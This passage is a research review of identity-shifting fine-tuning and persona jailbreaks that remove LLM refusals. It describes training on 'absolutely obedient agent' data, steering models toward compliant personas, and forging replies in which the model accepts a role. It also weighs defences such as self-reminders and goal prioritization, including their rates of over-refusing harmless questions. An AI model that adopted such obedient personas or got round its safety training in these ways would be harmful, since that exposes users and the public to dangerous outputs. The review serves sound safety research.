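These findings all come from one model, but a later study of three models also found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when it no longer refuses it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last of the template tokens that follow it.

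At the end of the request, a model's representations of harmful requests it had wrongly answered mostly resembled those of harmful requests it had refused. At the last marker, they resembled those of harmless requests it had answered. The first position therefore seems to hold mainly the model's judgement of harm, and the second mainly its decision whether to refuse. Deleting the markers, without changing the request, reduced the share of harmful requests refused from 100% to 85.3% on Llama-2, from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama-3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2.

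Zhao and colleagues then altered the models' hidden states directly. After each harmless request, they asked whether it could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states in the harm direction made the models answer affirmatively, but pushing them in the refusal direction still produced "No", as if the models were declining without having changed their judgement that the request was harmless.

When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harm signal barely changed. Leong and colleagues saw it drop after layer 19, but they probed the last token before the answer, where the decision to refuse is more prominent. Because of this choice of position, what survived in Llama-2 in the AOA result may be partly an inclination to refuse, which the model no longer acts on, as well as a recognition of harm.

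### Opening with a refusal

To study the second stage, Leong and colleagues collected the most common first tokens of answers to harmful requests and compared their logits before and after training. The table gives the average change for some of them:

| First token | AOA data | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | −6.6 | −14.9 |
| "Sorry" | −5.1 | −10.3 |
| "Unfortunately" | −2.7 | −7.2 |
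| "Here" | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| "Of" | +8.6 | not listed |
| "1" | not listed | +12.9 |

The tokens that gained most match the training data. "Of" starts the AOA character's fixed opening, and "1" starts a numbered list of instructions.

Among the tokens whose logits fell, most of which begin refusals, the average drop was 3.9 for the AOA data and 7.0 for the harmful data. Because odds depend exponentially on logits, these drops divide a token's odds relative to an unchanged token by about 49 and 1,100, respectively. The two averages cover slightly different sets of tokens. For the eight tokens in both sets, the gap is a little wider, with average drops of 3.9 and 8.0.

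The tokens that gained did so by nearly the same amount in both versions, +3.9 for the AOA data and +4.1 for the harmful data. AOA training therefore left more of the original refusal tendency in place and worked more by boosting a competing opening. The boost was enough to overcome the remaining refusal tendency. "Of" gained 8.6 and "Sorry" lost 5.1, a combined change of 13.7, which multiplies the odds of "Of" over "Sorry" by about 900,000.

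To trace these changes to particular components, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an intermediate output and shows which tokens that output favours. The last layer's MLP contributed most. Both kinds of training made it favour compliant openings much more strongly but had little influence on its effect on refusal words. Attention after layer 23 also favoured compliant openings more.

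Openly harmful data weakened the support that MLPs at around layers 18 to 23 gave to refusal words, whereas AOA data left it largely unchanged. The probes had also begun to fail after about layer 19, so Leong and colleagues infer that harmful data interrupt the refusal signal by suppressing these MLPs. The overlap in layers makes this plausible, but they did not test it by restoring the MLPs' original outputs and checking whether the refusals returned.

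In the AOA version, then, the middle layers still push towards a refusal, but the upper layers outweigh them. This fits both shallow safety alignment, in which a small change to the opening of a response is enough to prevent a refusal, and Kazdan and colleagues' finding that AOA training mainly made refusal openings rarer.

### Completing the refusal

If AOA training changes only the opening of a response, a model that starts with a refusal should also finish it. Kazdan and colleagues later reported the opposite of what Leong and colleagues had found on this point.

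Leong and colleagues had the original model write five refusals to each harmful request, cut these off at various lengths, and made the fine-tuned versions continue from there. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the continuation contained unsafe content. Their measure was a ratio:

$$\text{normalised unsafe rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe answers with a supplied refusal opening}}{\text{unsafe answers without one}}$$

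Even with 50 tokens of refusal supplied, the ratio stayed around 50% for both versions. It was generally higher after AOA training than after harmful training. Adding Llama-2's default system prompt, which tells the model to be safe, helped only a little. In Kazdan and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by contrast, only 5% of answers were harmful after a forced refusal.

Part of the gap comes from the measures, since one study reports a ratio and the other a plain rate. Kazdan and colleagues' figures for the obedient identity can be converted:

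| Model and number of training examples | Harmful, no forced refusal | Harmful after a forced refusal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 1,000 | 73% | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B, 5,000 | 73% | 5% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, 5,000 | 69% | 17% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 1,000 | 53% | 32% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 5,000 | 49% | 14% | 29% |

The conversion closes little of the gap for Llama-3, but after 1,000 examples Gemma's ratio is as high as the one Leong and colleagues found. A forced refusal evidently protects some models much better than others. It is unclear why Gemma did better with more training.

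The studies' disagreement over which kind of data is worse is harder to reconcile. Kazdan and colleagues' rate for Llama-3 trained on openly harmful data was 78% after a forced refusal and 96% without one. The ratio of the two is about 81%, far above the 7% for absolutely obedient agent (AOA) data. Leong and colleagues found the AOA data slightly worse than the harmful data. Using plain rates instead of ratios does not reverse the order in Kazdan and colleagues' figures.

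The experiments also differed in almost everything else:

| | Leong and colleagues | Kazdan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B |
| Training data | ten original AOA conversations, half of them about the character itself | up to 5,000 ordinary tasks with the AOA prompt and opening added |
| Training length | five epochs | one epoch |
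| Refusal opening | varied, up to 50 tokens | one short fixed phrase |
| Judge | Llama Guard 2 | GPT-4o |

The length of the opening makes the disagreement harder to explain, because 50 tokens of refusal should restrain a model more than a few words. The number of examples does not easily explain it either. Training on ten of Kazdan and colleagues' examples left Llama-3 at 8%, against 9% before training, so they had no effect comparable to that of the ten original conversations on Llama-2. The conversations in which the character promises to obey might teach a model to override its own refusal, but neither team tested them separately.

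Other experiments are a reason to be cautious about the high ratio on Llama-2. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the base version of the same model with a five-word refusal opening, the ratio was only 3%. A base model has had no safety training, so a ratio of 50% would mean either that the AOA data had actively taught Llama-2 to abandon refusals or that Llama Guard 2 was flagging answers that another judge would pass.

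High ratios do occur elsewhere, though. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca. A refusal opening reduced the attack success rate from 85.70% to 34.85% (a ratio of 41%) in the version with only light safety training, and from 59.60% to 2.12% (4%) in the version with more. The amount of earlier safety training can therefore produce a gap as wide as the disputed one. But Leong and colleagues chose Llama-2-7B-Chat for its extensive safety training, so its ratio should have been low if this were the explanation.

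A crossed experiment could settle the question. Researchers would train both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on both sets of AOA data, with a set of openly harmful examples for comparison, and repeat each run several times. They would test every version with the short and the long refusal openings, have the same judge score all the answers, and report plain rates as well as ratios. The easiest first step would be to give Leong and colleagues' model the short fixed opening and have GPT-4o judge the answers. If the ratio fell to a few percent, the disagreement would come mainly from the measurement. If it stayed near 50%, the cause would have to be the model or the training data.

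### Whether the ability to refuse is lost or hidden

A model that still detects harm after AOA training should be easy to repair. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They propose that performance on a task depends on both knowledge and the model's ability to apply it to the task, which they call task alignment. New training can disrupt task alignment while leaving the knowledge intact. The model then appears to have lost knowledge it still has, which they call spurious forgetting.

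Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the ten original AOA examples for ten epochs, in batches of ten, takes only ten weight updates. In one experiment, this training raised the share of harmful AdvBench requests that the model failed to refuse from 0% to 99.80%.

To repair the model, Zheng and colleagues took ten harmful requests from another source, such as requests for help cheating on an exam or faking an alibi. They had the original Llama-2 refuse each one, then trained the AOA version on those refusals for another ten epochs with the same batch size and learning rate. The share of AdvBench requests that the model failed to refuse fell to 0.77%, about 4 of 520.

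Ten refusals can hardly teach a model which of 520 unfamiliar requests are harmful. The simplest explanation is that the model could still recognize harmful requests after AOA training, and that the ten refusals only made it use this ability again when answering. The AOA examples contained only harmless tasks, so they had not contradicted anything the model knew about harm.

#### A controlled test of forgetting

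Zheng and colleagues also tested the idea on a new model, so that they could control exactly what it knew. They trained it on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then taught it about 20,000 other people, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 weight updates.

They then briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the people in the first group and tested it on the other half. Retraining at the point where accuracy had collapsed restored it to nearly 100%, and retraining at the end of the second stage still restored it to 96%. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts throughout.

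The same effect appeared in an ordinary series of fine-tuning tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 71.25% on classifying the tone of financial discussions, but 0% after later training on science questions. After training on the next task, arithmetic, it scored 62.41%. Arithmetic problems contain nothing about the tone of central bankers, so the skill can't have disappeared during the science training.

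#### What the recovery test leaves open

The AOA test has no equivalent of the people held back in the biography experiment. A model trained on ten refusals might learn to refuse everything, which would earn it an almost perfect score on AdvBench. Zheng and colleagues did not report how the repaired model handled harmless requests. One of their ten refusals was even to a question about how to evict a tenant legally.

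This concern is realistic. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a study of how to undo the damage from fine-tuning, reports that one model refused 100% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, but its refusals of safe requests rose from 2.8% to 15.6%. A useful control would be to take a model with no safety training, train it on the same ten refusals, and test it on harmful and harmless requests. If it learned to refuse only the harmful ones, the recovery would mainly show that refusing is quick to learn.

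Other repairs make it less likely that a repaired model relearns safety from scratch. *Spectral Unforgetting* recovers safety after ordinary fine-tuning without safety examples, by removing the part of the weight change that it treats as noise. *When Safety Routing Breaks* needed ten safety examples to bring the attack success rate to 0% after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 safety examples after training on 5,000 ordinary ones. It concludes that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Neither result concerns the AOA data, but both suggest that a model can still recognise harmful requests when it stops refusing them.

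Models also recover quickly from training on openly harmful data, so quick recovery does not distinguish AOA data from it. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 500 openly harmful examples and then on a single refusal. The attack success rate fell from 98.5% to 0.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 99.1% to 16.4% on Mistral-7B and from 99.1% to 10.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, in each case below the rate before any fine-tuning. Which model had written the refusal made little difference. Leong and colleagues had found that harmful data blur the signal in the upper layers but leave it readable in the middle ones, which may be enough for the repair to work.

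#### Which layers have to change

Zheng and colleagues also repeated the AOA training with the weights of some of the lowest layers frozen. The model still failed to refuse 79.61% of the AdvBench requests with three layers frozen, but only 1.15% with six frozen.

This need not conflict with Leong and colleagues' finding that the main effects on the first word are in the upper layers. A change to the lower layers alters the input to every layer above, so training can change the lower layers and have its largest visible effect near the output. Freezing may also have kept the model from learning the AOA role. In Zheng and colleagues' sample answers, the model with frozen layers refuses in its usual style, without the character's opening. Its answers to harmless AOA tasks would show whether it had learned the role but still refused harmful requests, or had never learned it.

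## Whether the new identity or the repeated wording does the work

The term "identity-shifting" suggests that the model writes the scam letter because it has taken on a new character that does not refuse. But the AOA examples also repeat the same few agreeable sentences, and the model may simply learn to begin with them. A harmful answer would then follow because safety training mainly changed how responses begin. In that case the character is incidental, and another agreeable phrase might work as well.

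If the new identity matters, rewording the examples should change little as long as they describe the same character, and removing the character should weaken the effect. If the repeated wording matters, rewording the examples should remove much of their effect, while removing the character should not. Both could matter, since a character's way of speaking is part of the character. The answer may also differ between prompts and training data, because fine-tuning can build a habit through repetition, which a role prompt cannot do.

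### Chat models as players of roles

The identity explanation draws on a view from *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023). Web text contains the words of many people and fictional characters, so a model that learns to continue it learns to predict what each of them would say. In this view, the chat assistant is one more character, and later training makes it the default. A role prompt is an instruction to play a different one.

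Two findings from 2025 suggest that fine-tuning can change a model's character as a whole. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to traits such as malice and flattery, and showed that training can shift a model along them, often unexpectedly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code could also give malicious answers to unrelated questions. These findings make it plausible that a narrow set of examples could bring out an obedient identity, though neither concerns one directly.

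### A direction that measures distance from the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character inside the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and jester. Under every prompt, they asked each model 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model classified each answer as playing the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, the researchers averaged the model's hidden states over the answers that played it and called the result a role vector.

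They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first direction ordered the roles in nearly the same way in all three models (correlations above 0.92), with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The ordinary assistant was 0.03 from the consultants' end, on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the next nine directions it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end, so only the first direction placed it near an extreme.

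To measure this more directly, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a difference between averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

The first term is the model's average hidden state when it answers as itself, and *r<sub>i</sub>* is the vector for role *i*. The further a hidden state lies along *v*, the more the model resembles its usual assistant.

The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. When the researchers added it to the hidden states of two base models and had the models complete sentences about their own job, the completions more often named jobs such as therapist or consultant. The assistant persona therefore appears to have developed largely from helpful human characters in the original training text, as the role-playing view would predict.

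*Many Are My Names* (2026) computed its own direction from the assistant to role-play personas. It found that strengthening certain internal features linked to narrative moved the model's state towards the personas, and that weakening them moved it back. It uses the direction only as a measuring scale, because computing it another way could give a somewhat different result.

### What steering along the axis does

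Lu and colleagues tested whether position on the axis affects behaviour by adding a multiple of *v* to the hidden states at a middle layer while the model was answering, a method called steering. A positive multiple pushes the model towards the assistant and a negative one pushes it away.

The researchers first tested how readily the models took on roles. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models normally adopt while still identifying themselves as AI. Asked its name while in the role of a debugger, Qwen answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. All three models took on new identities more often when steered this way, Llama most of all. With much stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote in mystical,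 theatrical prose whatever the role.

The second test used persona-based jailbreaks from a dataset by Shah and colleagues, in which a system prompt gives the model a character likely to comply. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 pairs of system prompts and questions, covering 44 kinds of harm. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Without the jailbreak prompts, the models gave harmful answers to only 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions.

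Steering towards the assistant made harmful answers significantly rarer, and steering away made them slightly more common. A related method, activation capping, reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without a loss of ability. The steered models seldom refused outright. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses, it normally suggested vandalism and cyberattacks. When steered towards the assistant, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead.

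This is the best evidence that a role prompt works partly by changing the character. Moving the model along the axis made a difference even though the prompt and the question stayed the same, so agreeable or commanding phrases in the text cannot fully explain the harmful answers.

However, the assistant is also harmless, and *v* reflects every difference between it and the average role. Steering towards the assistant may therefore add harmlessness directly, without restoring an identity. Lu and colleagues conclude only that the assistant end of the axis at least partly encodes the default harmless persona. The characters in their published examples also have strong aims of their own, unlike an agent whose only trait is obedience.

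### Obedience is not the same as distance from the assistant

Leaving the assistant character does not by itself make a model harmful. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the model a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request, using 2,750 first turns and 440 harmful requests. The further the first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers. First answers near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

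An obedient agent is hard for this account to explain because it resembles the assistant in most ways. It has no life story, speaks politely and does the tasks it receives. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, provide some evidence on whether obedience lies along the Assistant Axis at all. They found a "compliant" direction in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by taking the difference between hidden states under system prompts for compliance and those under prompts for the opposite trait.

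The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Between the compliant direction and the Assistant Axis it was 0.10 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, so becoming more compliant is almost unrelated to moving away from the assistant, and if anything moves the model slightly towards it. Between the compliant direction and the refusal direction it was −0.18 for Llama and −0.28 for Qwen. Both values are far from −1, so becoming more compliant is not just the reverse of refusing.

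Zhong and Li then added the compliant direction to the models' hidden states and sent them 313 harmful requests. They sorted the answers into refusals, compliant answers and degenerate ones, which were incoherent or leaked only part of the information:

| | Refused | Complied | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, normal | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, steered | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
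| Qwen2.5-7B, normal | 69.0% | 5.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, steered | 31.9% | 30.0% | 38.0% |

The steering removed nearly all of Llama's refusals, but more than half of the answers were unusable. A second judge, which scores how harmful the content is, counted only 7.0% of them as successful attacks.

Zhong and Li conclude that a compliant persona stops the model from expressing a refusal it has already computed. Their main evidence is that removing the compliant direction restored Llama's refusals to 96.8%, whereas removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. But they removed the compliant direction at layer 20, where they had added it, so this mostly cancels their own intervention. Removing it at layer 22 is a more informative test, and this still restored refusals to 85.9%, so the steering had not yet irreversibly changed the answer two layers later. This fits Leong and colleagues'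 finding that AOA training leaves the earlier refusal signal in place and overrides it in the upper layers.

It is less certain that the compliant direction represents a persona. It came from instructions to be compliant, so it may represent a readiness to do what the user says rather than a particular character.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) steered a model along the same internal direction under two characters, an evil persona set by a prompt and the model's usual assistant. Under the evil persona, steering raised the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 0% to 95%, while the same amount of steering under the assistant produced only 45%.

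The gap of 50 percentage points shows that the character in the prompt can matter a great deal. But the evil prompt achieved nothing without steering, because the model refused to play the role. The 45% shows that a model can also comply without taking on a new character. Answers given as the assistant stayed at the bottom of the paper's scale for how evil they sounded, however strong the steering was. For role prompts, harmful compliance therefore doesn't require a new character, but a new character can make it much more likely once the model accepts the role.

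### Shuffled and reworded training examples

For the training data, Xie and colleagues pose the main challenge to the identity explanation. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the ten AOA conversations in their original order, and the model fulfilled 78% of the requests in a subset of AdvBench. When they shuffled the same ten conversations and retrained the model, the rate fell to as low as 8%. Because shuffling doesn't change the character described in the examples, Xie and colleagues argue that the identity explanation could be incomplete or even wrong.

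In the original order, five conversations about the character, with nearly identical answers, come before five harmless tasks. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the five conversations with more varied sentences, and the success rate again fell sharply. It also fell when they replaced the conversations with more harmless tasks. They suggest that the attack depends on how similar the answers in the first few examples are, and that the identity plays little part.

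#### Why the order might matter

The shuffling result is hard to square with the original training method. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 in batches of ten, so that each update used all ten examples at once. In its simplest form, such an update is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \nabla_\theta\, \ell_i$$

where η is the learning rate and ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the loss on example *i*. A sum is the same in any order, so shuffling should have no effect. With batches of five, by contrast, the first update would come entirely from the conversations about the character and the second from the tasks, and shuffling would mix the two.

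Xie and colleagues say they used the same settings as the original study. If that includes its batch size of ten, something other than the order must have caused the drop. If they used smaller batches, the order could have caused it, but it could not have mattered in the original Llama-2 experiment or in the one by Leong and colleagues, who also used batches of ten.

Chance could also be the cause. But in the repeated runs that *LoX* reports, success rates on each of two unprotected versions of Llama-2-7B differed by at most 13 percentage points, so a chance drop of 70 points looks unlikely. Only Mistral-7B varied that much.

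The 8% is also the lowest of several results, and picking the lowest tends to exaggerate an effect. If one training run in ten failed for some unrelated reason, a researcher who tried ten shuffles would have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure. Xie and colleagues also shuffled the AOA data when they compared ten models, and Llama-2 still reached 50%. That test used more requests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the typical effect of shuffling is probably well below 70 points.

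#### What the rewording shows

The rewording experiment is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the batch size. If only the described character mattered, describing it in more varied sentences should have worked about as well. The result therefore rules out the simplest version of the identity explanation, in which the examples affect the model only through their meaning.

The identity may still matter, because ten examples and a few updates are very little training, and a model may need the repetition to learn the character. The simplest check would be to ask the models trained on the reworded examples who they are. If they answered that they were AOA but still refused harmful requests, the identity alone would not be enough to make them comply. If they gave their old name, the training would have failed to teach the identity, so the experiment would not have tested its effect.

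Replacing the conversations about the character with tasks is less informative because it removes much of the identity as well as the repeated answers, so a weaker effect would be expected under either explanation.

Xie and colleagues also return to something like the identity explanation when they suggest that weaker models are easier to "persuade" to be absolutely obedient, which assumes that the message of the examples matters.

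#### Testing without the identity prompt

The original tests kept the AOA system prompt, but the Llama-2 model that Leong and colleagues trained was about as harmful without it. In that case at least, the training did more than teach the model to accept a role assigned by a prompt.

The result of this test is consistent with both explanations. The model may have learned a habit of agreeing that no longer depends on the prompt, or it may equally have learned the identity, since half of the training examples have it describe itself as the obedient character.

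The changes in the model's first words look more like a habit of wording than a new identity. The score for "Ful" rose most, by 9.1, slightly more than the score for "Of", which starts the character's fixed opening. "Ful" also looks like the start of a phrase that recurs in the training answers. "Sure", which could open almost any helpful reply, rose by only 1.4. Relative to a token whose score did not change, the odds of "Ful" rose by a factor of about 9,000 and the odds of "Sure" by about 4. Training strengthened specific phrases far more than agreement in general. But AOA uses these phrases all the time, so a model that had learned to play the character would use them too.

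### An agreeable opening without an identity

Kazdan and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they trained models on the same answers with and without the obedient character. Besides their enlarged AOA data, they used the HelpSteer answers with only an ordinary agreeable opening (no system prompt and no new name) and with nothing added. The table gives the share of harmful requests that three models fulfilled after training on 5,000 examples:

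| | Obedient identity | Agreeable opening only | Unmodified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73% | 56% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49% | 37% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 69% | 79% | 60% |

The unmodified HelpSteer data raised Llama's rate from 8.7% to 47%, about 60% of the increase under the obedient identity. HelpSteer isn't entirely innocuous, since OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 10% of it, but it contains neither the obedient character nor a fixed opening. A large loss of safety therefore requires neither, at least with thousands of examples.

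Adding the agreeable opening raised the rate further on all three models, though by only 3 percentage points on Gemma. The obedient identity did better than the opening alone on Llama and Gemma, by 17 and 12 points, but worse on Mistral, by 10. These differences are larger than chance would normally produce with 300 test answers. But the reported margins of error, about 3 points, match what 300 answers alone would give, so they seem to leave out variation between training runs. The runs in *LoX* varied a lot on Mistral, so that model's result could easily change if someone repeated the training.

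#### Fewer refusals but less harm

The Llama results also suggest that the identity does more than prevent refusals at the start of an answer. The model with the obedient identity began 17.3% of its answers with a refusal, compared with 13.0% for the model with only the agreeable opening, yet it gave more harmful answers. The difference in refusals is 13 answers out of 300 and could be chance, but if the identity worked only by preventing these refusals, the model that had learned it should have refused less often than the other.

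The difference must therefore arise in the answers that don't begin with a refusal. Rearranging the formula of Kazdan and colleagues gives the share of these answers that turned out harmful (*H*), where *R* again stands for an opening refusal:

$$P(H \mid \text{not } R) = \frac{P(H) - P(H \mid R)\,P(R)}{1 - P(R)}$$

This comes to (0.73 − 0.009) / 0.827, or about 87%, for the obedient identity and (0.56 − 0.004) / 0.87, or about 64%, for the agreeable opening. The calculation uses the rate of harm after a refusal from tests in which the researchers forced the refusal, but that term is too small to affect the result much.

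So the model with only the agreeable opening more often failed to follow through. In one sample answer, it said it was happy to help with insider trading and currency manipulation, then apologised and declined. The obedient identity did not always prevent this. A Gemma model trained on that identity said it was fulfilling the instruction, then advised the user not to trick a grandmother into changing her will.

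The new identity may add to the effect of removing the refusal opening, because a model that has just called itself an obedient agent would be out of character if it then refused. But the two sets of data also differ in other ways. The AOA version has a system prompt that demands obedience, and its opening announces that the requested answer follows, while the other opening only expresses willingness to help. Either difference could make the model more likely to give the answer without any change of identity.

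The identity's advantage over the agreeable opening also depends on the amount of data. With 100 examples, the two gave almost the same rate on Llama (20% for the identity and 22% for the opening), but on Gemma the identity gave a much higher rate (26% compared with 7%). With ten examples, neither had much effect.

The evidence on training data therefore suggests that neither the new identity nor the repeated wording fully explains the effect on its own. Training can remove a model's refusals without the obedient character, and describing the character is not enough if the wording varies too much. Yet on two of the three models, the full AOA version did more harm than an agreeable phrase alone. To test whether the identity caused the difference, researchers would need to remove the name and the system prompt but keep the AOA opening and its promise to carry out the instruction. If the harmfulness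 rate on Llama stayed near 73%, the wording would be enough to explain the result there. If it fell towards 56%, the name or the system prompt would be the likely cause, and testing each separately would show whether the new identity matters or only the order to obey.

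## Defences against role prompts

A role prompt only adds text to a conversation, so a defender has several chances to counter it. The application can add text around the user's message. Before release, the developer can train the model to rank instructions, or to refuse in the same way whatever character it is playing. While the model is running, the provider can screen requests and answers or adjust the model's hidden states. Tests of these defences need to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests as well as the attack success rate, because a model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak.

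### Reminders around the user's message

The simplest defence, like the attack, is text added to the prompt. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) put short passages before and after the user's message, telling ChatGPT to be responsible and not to produce harmful or misleading content. They had noticed that many jailbreaks work by putting ChatGPT into a special "mode", and hoped that a mode set by the application would take precedence over one set by the user. The method needs no training or access to the weights, so anyone who builds on a model can use it.

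For their test, they collected jailbreak prompts from a public website and kept the 58 that succeeded on ChatGPT more than 20% of the time. All but one of these gave the model a persona that was exempt from the usual rules, so the results are almost entirely about role prompts. The researchers combined each prompt with ten harmful requests:

| | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, March 2023) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
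| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna-13b | 86.7% | 69.6% |

The reminder did little to protect Vicuna. Xie and colleagues think this is because a reminder can only bring out values that a model has already learned, and Vicuna had little safety training.

Using the passages both before and after the message worked better than using only one, and the one before was more useful. Praise worked slightly better than a plain reminder or a warning. Having GPT-4 repeatedly revise the reminder in response to its failures lowered the attack success rate further.

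The reminder had little effect on most ordinary tasks. The largest loss was in judging whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.0%, apparently because ChatGPT chose the cautious "neutral" answer more often. ChatGPT also wrote more about its own responsibility. The tasks did not include harmless questions that sound dangerous, which a cautious model is most likely to refuse.

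Attackers can adapt to a reminder. Prompts that told ChatGPT to ignore the surrounding text generally did not defeat the reminder, although their success depended on the exact wording. Jailbreak prompts that forbade the model to give warnings or to mention that it was a responsible AI were harder to stop.

The reminder had a bigger weakness in tests of whether ChatGPT would reveal email addresses. With an ordinary jailbreak prompt, it cut the success rate for Enron addresses from 62.6% to 21.0%. With a prompt that also included an invented reply in which ChatGPT accepted the role, the rate fell only from 93.2% to 80.0%. The reminder evidently does much less once the conversation appears to show that the model has accepted the role.

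### Stating which goal comes first

A reminder stresses safety but does not tell the model what to do when safety conflicts with an instruction to stay in character. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, argued that reminders fall short for this reason. Their explanation of jailbreaks is similar to the competing-objectives account, and their remedy is to state which objective takes priority.

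The added text first instructs the model to put safety above helpfulness whenever the two conflict. It then gives two worked examples, a harmless question with a full answer and a harmful one with a refusal. Finally, it instructs the model to write a short analysis of whether answering would violate this priority before responding. The application can hide the analysis from the user.

The researchers combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions. They chose questions that had been especially easy to jailbreak in earlier work, so the rates without a defence are high. Three of their prompt categories are role prompts or close to them: one assigns a single role, one assigns several (usually a good character and a bad one), and one claims to switch on an unrestricted mode. The last column of the table comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how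 to kill a Python process.

| Model | Defence | One role | Several roles | Unrestricted mode | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | 93.8% | 87.1% | 75.0% | 17.2% |
| | Self-reminder | 37.5% | 65.7% | 27.5% | 27.6% |
| | Goal priority | 2.5% | 5.0% | 1.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4 | None | 70.6% | 20.0% | 75.8% | 17.2% |
| | Self-reminder | 2.5% | 5.0% | 26.7% | 20.4% |
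| | Goal priority | 1.9% | 0% | 1.7% | 24.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 94.4% | 87.1% | 75.0% | 42.8% |
| | Self-reminder | 73.8% | 87.9% | 70.8% | 71.2% |
| | Goal priority | 75.6% | 63.6% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Vicuna-33B | None | 96.2% | 100% | 96.7% | 9.6% |
| | Self-reminder | 80.6% | 100% | 92.5% | 41.6% |
| | Goal priority | 26.9% | 46.4% | 27.5% | 23.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 4.0% | 15.8% | 21.7% | 35.6% |
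| | Self-reminder | 0.6% | 4.3% | 5.0% | 79.6% |
| | Goal priority | 0.6% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 56.0% |

On ChatGPT, goal priority reduced successful single-role attacks from 150 of 160 to 4. The self-reminder was weakest against prompts with several roles, perhaps because a model that gives two answers can follow the reminder in one and the jailbreak in the other. The lowest figures are approximate because the classifier that judged the answers was wrong about 4% of the time.

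The examples and the analysis both helped. Single-role prompts succeeded on ChatGPT 17.5% of the time without the examples and 25.0% of the time without the analysis. The exact wording of the defence mattered less. Across seven variants of the wording, the average success rate for all types of attack on ChatGPT was 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

Both defences made models refuse more harmless questions in most cases. Averaged over seven models, the refusal rate on these questions rose from 23.9% to 51.4% with the self-reminder and to 36.3% with goal priority. GPT-4 refused 17 more of the 250 questions with goal priority. Goal priority also shortened ordinary answers, especially from small models. On one set of everyday requests, a judge preferred Vicuna-7B's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 72.5% of the time without goal priority and 50.0% of the time with it.

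Goal priority barely helped Vicuna-7B against single roles but helped Vicuna-33B a good deal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are easier to defend because they follow the defender's instructions more closely. *Raccoon* similarly found that GPT-4 became the best model at keeping a secret once the developer told it to.

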